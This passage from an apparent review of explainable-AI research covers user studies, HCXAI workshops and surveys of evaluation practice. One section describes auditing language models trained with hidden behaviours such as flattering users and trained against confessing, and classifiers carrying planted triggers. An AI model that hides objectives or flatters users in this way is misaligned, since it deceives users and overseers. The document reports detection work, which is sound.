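The third row represents a tester who has no tagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert her. But their rule of thumb treats a similarity below 0.4 as weak, so the gradient maps of the two networks did look different. That difference would not help a tester who has no second network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown cues after all, but its method does not test whether a person would notice them.

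The 2022 paper also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 to 5, as in the earlier study, but some saw no explanations. One group knew that the model might rely on spurious cues and the other did not. The table gives median ratings.

| Help | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
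|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as stripes. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. The warning did not help people who saw no explanations.

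The explanations can fairly be called "ineffective" if the aim is to get a faulty model rejected, but they seem to have raised some doubt, although the measure was crude. On a five-point scale, unwarned people who saw saliency maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanations gave both the same median rating.

### Explaining a mistake that people know about

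*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people understand particular errors. Crowdworkers saw a picture with its correct label, learned that an algorithm had mislabeled it, and had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. Some also saw five saliency maps of the picture.

In the first of two experiments, people with maps were right 73% of the time, compared with 81% for people without them. The second was better controlled, because both groups saw the same 200 pictures and nobody took part in both. The researchers had also sorted the errors by their likely cause.

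| Likely cause of the error | Pictures | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The model saw only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The model chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The model went by the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All | 200 | 73% | 63% |

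People did significantly worse with the maps on the errors in the fourth row. This is discouraging because these errors come from shortcuts, where an explanation ought to help most. For example, the algorithm labeled a bathroom "shower curtain" when there was no curtain.

The task may not have been a fair test of the maps. The other four options were chosen at random from about 1,000 labels, so people could often work out the answer from what the object looked like. Seeing five maps at once may have distracted them from doing this, much as the visible weights seem to have distracted people from the apartment with three bathrooms. Eighteen pictures is also a very small sample, and Shen and Huang did not test whether any single map would have helped.

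### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for finding unknown faults by training an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer for each of 12 triggers. The triggers included small patches, everyday objects and changes to the style of the whole picture. Ordinary test pictures might never contain a trigger, so they mainly studied tools that generate new pictures designed to produce a chosen answer.

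The study had 1,000 participants. For each of nine tools, 100 people looked at its pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. The remaining 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 49% of the time with the best single tool, and only slightly more often with all nine together. No tool was successful with the style triggers.

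Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task, marking the trigger in pictures that already contained one. Most did not reliably do this better than a simple edge detector.

Real faults may be harder to find than these planted ones. The list of options told people what the fault might be, which a developer would not know. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. But developers know more about neural networks than crowdworkers do and can run their own tests.

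A follow-up competition had better results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a new record on the benchmark, although the style triggers remained hard to find. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers by any method, and two of the five entries found all four. Both compared the faulty network with a sound one. This helps when a developer has an earlier version she trusts, but often there isn't one.

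### When did explanations expose a fault?

The husky classifier is still the clearest case of explanations helping people find a model's fault, because nearly all the students named snow as a possible cue after seeing LIME explanations. Snow is easy to see and everyone knows it is not part of a wolf, but a blurred background is much harder to spot.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites 2015 work by Kulesza and others as evidence that people debug a model better when they have an accurate idea of how it behaves.

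Explanations can also reveal more when software combines many of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides pictures into named parts and averages how much each part contributes to the network's answers. When the researchers used a watermark as the spurious cue, it began to stand out clearly at a watermarking rate of about 15%. This would save a tester from looking through hundreds of maps. However, the researchers had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of parts, and without that change the method could not have identified the fault by name.

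### AI agents as auditors

By 2026, some researchers were using language models as auditors. This let them repeat a test many times, which is not possible with people who have learned the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective.

For their benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being skeptical of AI regulation. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

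The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, and did not look inside the tested model. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

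One of the internal tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often name. It gave little benefit overall, but for one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, it raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. The features it found were related to regulation, so the agent knew what to ask about. With three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on that model. In other cases, the agent had relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, as the data scientist did with the spike at age 38.

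Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, report a much higher success rate on simpler models. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor that worked backwards. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could only submit made-up patients and read the predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. A script the researchers wrote to detect these kinds of flaws found all 24.

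GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems, and 60% of those that a program could check failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the test does not show how well it would find a kind that nobody had thought of.

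## What did the human-centered workshops study in place of algorithms?

HCXAI researchers studied the people around an AI system, asking who needs an explanation, why they want one, and where they will use it. They relied mostly on interviews, design exercises and studies of people's impressions. Their work gives good evidence of what people find missing from technical explanations, but little evidence that adding it improves decisions.

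### Explainable to whom?

Ehsan and Riedl (2020) named the approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. They argued that designing a good explanation requires knowing who will read it, since the engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need to know different things.

Ehsan and Riedl's argument grew out of a project on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. One program learned to play the game, and a second gave a running commentary in plain English on the reasons for each move. To train the second program, the researchers collected over 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 human players. The commentary therefore imitated what a person might say about a move, and Ehsan and Riedl accepted that this made it less accurate about how the first program had decided.

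The researchers tried two versions of the commentary. One used only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which was all the playing program considered, and the other used the whole screen. The whole-screen version was meant to give more detail, which people generally preferred, but it could mention things that had played no part in the program's decision. In the terms Jacovi and Goldberg proposed the same year, people preferred plausibility at the expense of faithfulness.

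Ehsan and Riedl then questioned two assumptions that they thought the field had left unexamined. The first was that explainability is a property of the model, when it may depend just as much on the reader. The second was that a good explanation gets people to accept the output. For tasks such as spotting fake news, they suggested explanations that encourage reasonable doubt. The experiments on over-reliance described earlier support their second criticism.

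The proposal for the first HCXAI workshop borrowed a theory from sociology, the "social construction of technology". According to this theory, different groups interpret a new technology differently, and its meaning settles only when they agree, which sociologists call closure. For example, a loan applicant might call a model explainable if she can find out how to get approved, while an engineer might mean that he can trace a fault. Ehsan and colleagues thought XAI was far from closure in 2021. They wanted researchers to state which people, purposes and settings they had in mind, without forcing everyone to accept one definition.

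### What do people ask about an AI system?

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) looked for gaps between the questions that XAI methods can answer and the questions users ask. They used the methods to identify nine kinds of question, such as why the system gave this output, why it did not give another, and what would have to change to get a different one. They then interviewed 20 designers and other staff who worked on AI products at IBM. Each participant listed users' questions from memory before going through cards with the researchers' questions.

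The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fit the nine kinds. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24, or 14% of the total, included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant, and what had happened to other people who used it.

Existing methods addressed most kinds of question people asked, at least in principle, but often not in a form people could use. One designer, who worked on a tool that predicted clothing sales, complained that LIME might attribute poor sales of a pair of trousers to their boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have sold better. This is the contrastive kind of question that Miller had found typical of everyday explanation. Another designer worked on a tool for managing deliveries. Its users wanted to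 know why a shipment would be late, because a phone call might solve a small problem but they could do nothing about the weather.

The designers often ranked questions about the system's performance last, especially for users without a background in AI. They thought people struggled to interpret an accuracy figure, and that the figure might not match users' own experience of the system. Yet in the hotel-review experiment, one sentence about the model's accuracy helped people at least as much as a heatmap did. Designers' beliefs about what users want can therefore be a poor guide to what would help those users.

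Liao and colleagues acknowledged that they had heard about users' questions secondhand, and from a single company. In a 2023 paper cited by *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), Sipos and others applied and extended the question bank to identify end users' needs. IBM researchers also made the bank into a practical tool. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) proposed that designers start with users' questions, use a guide to match them to explanation methods, and evaluate the result against the same questions. They demonstrated the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

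### Who was getting explanations in practice?

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and others interviewed people at organizations that used explanations. They found that most explanations were for machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, and few were for the people affected by a model's decisions. The typical reader of a SHAP chart may therefore have been an engineer, even though many XAI papers opened with the example of a patient or a loan applicant.

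Hong, Hullman and Bertini also interviewed practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. *Expanding Explainability*, by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, summarizes the study: people in different roles often made sense of a model together, comparing their ideas of how it worked. They were trying to build trust in each other as well as in the model. Most of the experiments described earlier would miss this because each participant worked alone.

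### What colleagues did with the AI's advice

*Expanding Explainability*, presented at CHI in 2021, extended the focus on groups. It describes a hypothetical salesperson who checks an AI's recommended price, finds the technical explanation convincing and still loses the sale. The reason might be a client's budget or a pandemic, neither of which the model accounted for. Ehsan and co-authors proposed "social transparency", showing people how their colleagues had responded to the AI's earlier advice.

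The researchers developed the design in four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, who wanted to know who had done what with the AI, when and why. They then interviewed 29 people, mostly in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. Each participant played a salesperson pricing software for a client. The AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind it. Participants named their own price and rated their confidence, then saw what three colleagues had done in the past, including a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

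| | Before seeing colleagues' decisions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. The researchers took this as a sign that the extra information made people more cautious about price and surer of their decisions. It could equally reflect conformity, since the prices moved much closer together and the example of a director selling below cost would tend to pull them down. The client was imaginary, so no one can say whether $74 was a better price than $111. Participants themselves worried about groupthink and deferring to senior staff. They also worried about privacy, having too much to read, and whether busy colleagues would write comments.

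A year earlier, Ehsan and Riedl had suggested a better test of the same idea, giving one group technical explanations and another both technical and social ones. In the 2021 study, everyone saw the technical explanation first and the colleagues' decisions second, so some of the change could have come from having a second chance to think. Ehsan and colleagues described their findings as "formative instead of evaluative", meaning they were developing the idea and had not yet tested whether it worked.

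There is still a good argument for social transparency. Unlike a SHAP explanation, a colleague's note about a client's budget can add information that was not already in the case, so it could raise the limit that Guo and colleagues described on how good people's decisions can be. The note is not an explanation if that means an account of the model's computation, but this matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to follow the advice.

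### Same robots, different readers

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the reader matters by comparing how people with and without a background in AI perceived the same explanations. One group was 96 students on a university AI course, and the other was 83 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups did not differ significantly in age or education. CHI published a later version in 2024 as *The Who in XAI*.

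Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but commented on them differently. The first gave reasons in plain English, the second only announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabeled numbers, the program's estimates of how good each possible move was. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities. The table lists only the statistically significant differences.

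| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons beat both others | Reasons and announcements beat numbers |
| Friendliness | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, then numbers, then announcements | No clear preference |
| Deserving a second chance | Reasons beat both others | Reasons and announcements beat numbers |
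| Understandability | Reasons, then announcements, then numbers | Reasons and announcements beat numbers |

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but thought the robot that displayed them was more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to diagnose a failure, although the numbers could not show why the program rated one move above another. Some people in the other group reasoned that a robot they could not understand must be clever. They also found the bare announcements reassuring, because the robot did what it said it would do.

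Since the robots behaved identically, the differences in rankings must have come from the commentary. The differences between the groups are harder to attribute to knowledge of AI, because students at one university and online workers differ in other ways. The study shows that training in AI does not protect people from reading too much into an explanation. It does not show that either group would have made worse decisions, because participants only watched and ranked the robots. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites evidence that gender and education also affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them, but says that understanding of these links is still limited.

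The robot that gave reasons came first overall, although its commentary was designed to sound plausible. Only the numerical commentary came directly from the program's decision process. A company that chose explanations by popularity would have picked the robot that gave reasons, and might have picked the whole-screen commentary in Frogger.

### Explanations that mislead by accident

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) used the robot study to introduce the term "explainability pitfall", which is something that misleads people although nobody intended it to. A "dark pattern" is a design that deliberately tricks people, such as a fake explanation written to win their trust. The researchers had displayed the robot's numbers in good faith and did not expect people to trust the numbers more because they were hard to understand. Someone who knew about this effect could turn the pitfall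 into a dark pattern by exploiting it.

Ehsan and Riedl recommended more studies with different kinds of user, training for designers and users, and explanations that make people stop and think. For instance, an interface could prompt users to consider what the robot would do if the numbers were different. The carbohydrate experiment suggests that interrupting people may reduce over-reliance but may also lead them to reject more good advice.

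The term is useful because it draws attention to harm that a company could cause without bad intentions. But Ehsan and Riedl admitted that researchers did not know enough to predict when an explanation would mislead people, and that a pitfall may become visible only after people have used the system. A designer would still have to test each explanation on its intended users.

### Is the program too broad to test?

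Interviews and design studies can reveal needs that experimenters had not thought of, such as the security analyst's wish to know what colleagues had done about an alert. They can also explain why people ignore a tool that works well in the laboratory. But studies of 20 or 29 volunteers cannot show how common a need is, and people are often wrong about what would help them, as the ratings in the meal experiments showed.

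A more serious objection is that the human-centered program may be impossible to refute. If an explanation can be a heatmap, a colleague's comment or a line of numbers, and its success depends on who reads it, why and where, then a researcher can blame any failure on the wrong audience or setting. The 2021 workshop proposal itself quotes a warning by Arrieta and others that claims about explainability lack a solid basis without proper metrics.

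Ehsan and colleagues responded in the same proposal that it was too early to settle on one interpretation or one set of methods. Because the value of an explanation depends on its audience, purpose and setting, they wanted researchers to test each explanation with its intended users, in the setting where they would use it. This is a good reason to study many kinds of explanation, and the two fraud studies show how much the setting can matter. It gives less support to the broad claim that human-centered explanations are better, which no single experiment could test.

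Narrower claims about social transparency can be tested. Some security analysts interviewed for *Expanding Explainability* said that newcomers escalate too many false alarms because they fear missing a real threat. Researchers could randomly give some newcomers their colleagues' notes on earlier alerts, then compare how many false alarms each group escalates and how many real threats it misses. If the notes reduced neither number, social transparency would have failed for the people and purpose it was supposed to suit.

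Liao and Varshney also describe more modest uses for human-centered research, including choosing between existing methods based on people's needs and finding those methods' faults. By 2022, human-centered researchers had already found such faults, mostly through experiments.

### From single predictions to language models and agents

The HCXAI series continued at CHI after 2022 and covered large language models in 2024 and AI agents by 2026. The questions of who, why and where still applied, but there was more to explain. A loan model gives one answer about one applicant, whereas a language model can write pages of text on any subject. An agent may also take many steps on someone's behalf, so people may need to know what it did and who approved it, as well as why it gave a particular answer.

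*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) argues again for social transparency, this time for language models. People can attach a record of who did what, when and why to an AI's output without changing the model or seeing inside it. This helps organizations that use a language model over the internet and have no access to its weights. Such a record could show them where a model tends to go wrong, but not what inside the model caused the mistake.

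Researchers were still asking people what they wanted to know. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes focus groups about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Participants read short scenarios and looked at a list of 13 kinds of information a system might provide. They put up to seven red dots on the kinds that would help them most, and up to seven blue dots on those they usually saw in practice. Information with many red dots and few blue ones is something people want but rarely get. As with the designers' questions in 2020, a researcher would still have to provide the information and see whether people did better with it.

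## How far did user testing spread in machine-learning research?

User testing of explanations grew quickly after 2018, but mostly at conferences on human-computer interaction. At the main AI conferences, about one in five papers with a new explanation method reported a user study, and that share hardly changed between 2016 and 2020. In a later count at three of those conferences, the share was about one in nine. A much lower figure, 0.7%, was published in 2025, but it comes from a search that was bound to miss many user studies.

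### Five counts

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers at twelve AI conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They found 312 papers that introduced a way to explain a model. Of these, 22% reported a user study, 58% reported a quantitative test and 33% offered only examples that looked reasonable. (A paper could have both a user study and a quantitative test.)

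In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 at three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They found that 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a general database of academic papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted 128 that tested explanations on people.

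Two other reviews collected only papers with user studies, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of all papers included one. Rong and colleagues listed 97 papers, mostly from nine leading conferences. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) collected 607 in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*.

| Review | Papers considered | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
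| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, at 12 AI conferences, 2014–2020 | about 69 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, at 3 machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | about 68 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI, in any field | 128 | 0.7% |
| Rong and colleagues | Only papers with user studies, 2018–2022 | 97 | – |
| Pičulin and colleagues | Only papers with user studies | 607 | – |

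The first two rows contain almost the same number of user studies, but the first covers seven years at twelve conferences and the second covers two years at three. So machine-learning researchers were probably publishing more user studies per year by 2023. The share of explanation papers with a user study was half as large, but there were far more of those papers.

The drop from 22% to 11% may not be a real decline. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and they did not read appendices, where some researchers may have put their user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues included all papers that were mainly about explainability. In their sample, 19% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the computations inside a trained network, often without an end user in mind. But leaving those papers out would raise the share only to about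 14%, even if none of them had a user study.

The 11% is also rough because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, but with 20 different questions, probably only one or two of those checks were about user studies. The true share could easily be several points higher or lower, though these counts show no sign that it rose after 2020.

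### Why is 0.7% too low?

Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Their list did not include "study", "survey" or "participants", so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched unless it also used one of the listed phrases. A paper that described its user study only in the main text would not have matched either.

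The researchers read the 253 papers the search returned, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested explanations on people. They did not check a sample of the remaining 18,001 papers, so the 0.7% figure is right only if none of those had a user study.

The other reviews show that this assumption is wrong. Nauta and colleagues found about 69 papers with user studies, and Rong and colleagues list 60 more from CHI and IUI, two conferences that Nauta and colleagues did not cover. Together that makes about 129 papers from fourteen conferences, while Suh and colleagues found 128 in the whole database. If all 607 papers in the 2025 collection were in the database, they would be 3.3% of the 18,254 papers, and that collection may be incomplete too.

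Suh and colleagues also left out workshop papers, which lowered their count. The effect on the percentage is unclear because workshop papers are missing from both the 128 and the 18,254.

The 18,254 papers are a questionable basis for comparison because a paper only had to use a term such as "XAI" or "interpretable machine learning" in its title or abstract to be included. A medical paper that used SHAP to list risk factors for a disease could qualify, even if it introduced no explanation method and did not claim that SHAP helps anyone. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some papers, such as those that use explanations for scientific discovery, may not need a user study. They think these are a small minority but did not count them.

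"Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans" argues that its conclusion would hold even if it had missed many user studies, since ten times as many would bring the share to only 7%. That is a fair defense of the claim that most papers on explainable AI do not test explanations on people, but it does not support the "fewer than 1%" in the title. The paper also reports that the 2017 scan of 23 papers found no tests with people, when it had found four.

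### Where did the user studies appear?

The bibliography in Rong and colleagues' review shows where most of the 97 papers appeared. It lists one NeurIPS paper twice, so only 96 are different.

| Where | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI, IUI and CSCW | 5 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 61 |
| NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| FAccT | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
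| Elsewhere, or no conference given | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 29 | 96 |

IUI had 32 of the papers, CHI had 28, and CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, had one. NeurIPS had ten. Rong and colleagues also searched ICML, which had hosted the WHI workshops, but found none there.

Rong and colleagues' list understates how many user studies AI conferences published. It includes only seven papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI up to 2020, whereas Nauta and colleagues found about 69 user studies at twelve AI conferences, including those three. Rong and colleagues searched by keyword, so they may have missed papers that were mainly about a new algorithm and included a small user study near the end.

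*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps. The user study was the main contribution in 48% of them and an addition to a paper about a new technique in the rest. Studies of the second kind deserve more caution because researchers who test their own method have an interest in a good result.

A wider search gives a better idea of overall growth. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counted 6 papers with user studies of XAI in 2018, 19 in 2019, 46 in 2020, 84 in 2021 and another 60 by July 2022. This search must also have missed some papers, because Rong and colleagues found eight for 2018. Still, the fourteenfold rise from 2018 to 2021 is too large to come only from how the researchers searched.

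### How good were the studies?

Pičulin and colleagues also found that most of the user studies in their 607 papers fell short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline or the use of placebo explanations. The participants and tasks bore little resemblance to the people and situations the explanations were meant for.

Rong and colleagues point out that when a study compares several explanations without a baseline, the one that does best may still be no better than no explanation. They add that most experiments did not first check whether the explanations were faithful, so some may have measured only the kind of placebo effect described earlier.

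Suh and colleagues found basic information missing from some of the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, which matters if the participants were colleagues who wanted the method to succeed.

Realistic participants were rare too. According to Nauta and colleagues, 23% of the papers with user studies tested explanations on domain experts, which is about 16 papers, or 5% of all those that introduced a method. Suh and colleagues noticed that many researchers recruited college students to test tools meant for people such as doctors or pilots. Others found suitable experts, but only two or three.

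Some of the questions could hardly produce a bad result for the new method. Suh and colleagues describe studies that asked people to say, yes or no, whether they thought a method was explainable, and others that asked them to choose between the new explanation and a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that user studies became the standard way to test explanations too quickly, before the field had clear guidelines. Researchers often reused questionable designs from earlier papers, so the results are hard to compare and may not carry over to real use.

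These faults would mostly make explanations look better than they are, so the faults are unlikely to account for the disappointing results of the better experiments, many of which had a baseline group. Consistent with this, studies with a higher risk of bias in Haag's meta-analysis tended to report larger gains.

### What do people who use these methods do?

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, asking each about a recent project. The most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust (20 people each), followed by debugging a model (18). Only three mentioned complying with regulations, although many papers on explanation cite the GDPR.

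Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation, used by 24 people, but they named 16 different techniques. Eighteen people chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because it was backed by rigorous research. The table shows how they evaluated their explanations. People could give more than one answer.

| Evaluation | People (of 34) |
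|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks | 13 |
| Used quantitative measures | 12 |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |

Twenty people aimed to increase trust, but at most four of them could have run a user study to check whether they had. Fifteen people said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped, including 15 who said they had helped significantly.

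The survey is too small to show how common any of this is. Even if the 34 people had been a random sample, the true share who run user studies could be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The 26 favorable answers are also weak evidence that explanations work. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. They also point out that the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood.

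Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore quantitative measures because nobody has shown that the measures matter in practice. That may be true, but their survey results do not establish it. Practitioners may also avoid the measures because they are unfamiliar or take time to set up.

### Did machine-learning conferences change?

Evaluation practices shifted mainly toward automatic tests. Nauta and colleagues found that over time fewer papers relied on examples alone and slightly more reported quantitative tests, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. By 2023 and 2024, papers that claimed to have tested faithfulness were five times as common as papers with user studies.

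Part of the reason is what the conferences reward. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) criticizes publishing habits in computer science for discouraging large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers offer no new method. In the sample from 2023 and 2024, 77% of papers proposed a new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that cost and delay also discourage machine-learning researchers from running user studies.

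There are also good arguments for omitting user studies from many papers. Besides the bias toward simple explanations discussed earlier, Nauta and colleagues mention that the studies' results are hard to replicate and that crowdworkers are often badly paid. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test on people.

Suh and colleagues reply that no drug company would sell a new drug without clinical trials, however much it believed in the biology. The comparison fits a method that doctors or judges are about to use, but most papers in drug research do not report a clinical trial, and nobody expects them to. A low share of user studies would matter less if researchers ran careful trials of the few methods that many people use, such as SHAP. The publishing habits described above especially discourage papers reporting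 such trials.

Suraj Srinivas helped run "XAI in Action", a workshop at NeurIPS in 2023 meant to attract papers on practical uses of explainable AI. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that few such papers arrived. A paper on practical uses need not include a user study, but the shortage suggests that many researchers still preferred to work on methods.

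The turn to user studies therefore mainly produced a literature at CHI, IUI and similar conferences, while user testing remained a minority practice in machine learning. ICML did accept the two position papers calling for change, one in 2025 and the other in 2026. Rudin and Wortman Vaughan, who had both taken part in WHI in 2018, co-wrote the second. It criticizes researchers for developing methods before deciding how to evaluate them, a criticism close to the one Doshi-Velez and Kim had made nine years earlier.

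## Why did this branch move away from the inner workings of models?

Most researchers who tested explanations on people had never studied the inner workings of models, so this branch moved away from them less than the section title implies. LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs. A saliency map may draw on a network's weights, but it shows only which pixels matter. Judging by their titles, perhaps two of the 17 WHI papers that Kim and colleagues collected in 2018 looked at what a model had learned internally. One was about visualizing a network that reads heart recordings, and the other about the learned lists of numbers a model uses to represent facts.

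It is harder to explain why the interest in users did not lead more researchers to study the inner workings of models. Four causes are plausible, and the best documented is a change in what counted as success, but its effect on that research is still an inference.

### A user study can do without a model

Liao and Varshney write that researchers once demanded explainability so they could understand their own models, but that it had become a requirement for people to trust and adopt AI. This changes the test of a successful explanation from whether it is true of the model to whether it benefits someone.

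Researchers could measure that benefit without a model. The "AI" in the meal and maze experiments was simulated, and Narayanan and colleagues wrote their rules about aliens by hand, so there was no network whose computations they could study. These choices were sensible because they let the researchers control exactly when the advice was wrong.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* (2020), while the change was happening, that researchers trained in deep learning wanted benchmarks for interpretability and those from HCI might prefer user studies. Olah and colleagues thought the field often judged whether a method was useful rather than whether it led to true statements about a network. One possible reason they gave was that it is very hard to make true statements about a whole network. If so, researchers may have measured usefulness partly because it was feasible to measure.

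### "Opening" the black box

The organizers of HCXAI argued against concentrating on the model. They subtitled their 2022 workshop "Beyond Opening the Black-Box of AI". In the proposal, Ehsan and colleagues wrote that who interacts with the black box matters at least as much as opening it. They also pointed to a growing area of research that makes a model's decisions accessible to users "rather than exactly describing how the model works".

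Upol Ehsan's essay *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI: the journey so far* describes a team with a troubled AI system for managing firewalls. The team's director assumed that a better model and better written explanations would fix it. Ehsan says this assumption rests on the myth that if you open the black box, everything else will be fine.

The argument is well documented, but it came too late to be the main cause. HCXAI first met in 2021, when many of the experiments described earlier had already appeared. Its organizers also said that opening the black box was not enough, but they did not say that nobody should try. They listed engineers among the people who need explanations. By 2024, Ehsan and colleagues were asking whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal for large language models.

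### What did reviewers want?

A careful description of one network's neurons offers neither the findings about people that would suit an HCI conference nor the new method that would suit a machine-learning one. Olah and colleagues sensed some anxiety among interpretability researchers that others saw the field's work as too qualitative to be scientific.

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) criticize reviewers for often expecting a new explanation method to come with a user study, which makes it hard to publish advanced techniques meant only for developers. They call it a fallacy that user studies are the ultimate test. End users never see the explanations a developer uses while building a model, and a test on inexperienced medical students could mislead researchers about a tool for expert radiologists.

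This complaint does not fit well with the counts of published papers. If only one in five or one in nine explanation papers at the main AI conferences included a user study, reviewers cannot have insisted on one very often. Biecek and Samek give no figures for rejected papers. They also speculate that companies may keep their best debugging tools secret, which would make such work look rarer than it is.

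The difference in what the fields reward is therefore well established, while its effect on internals research is not.

### Small models and single pieces of advice

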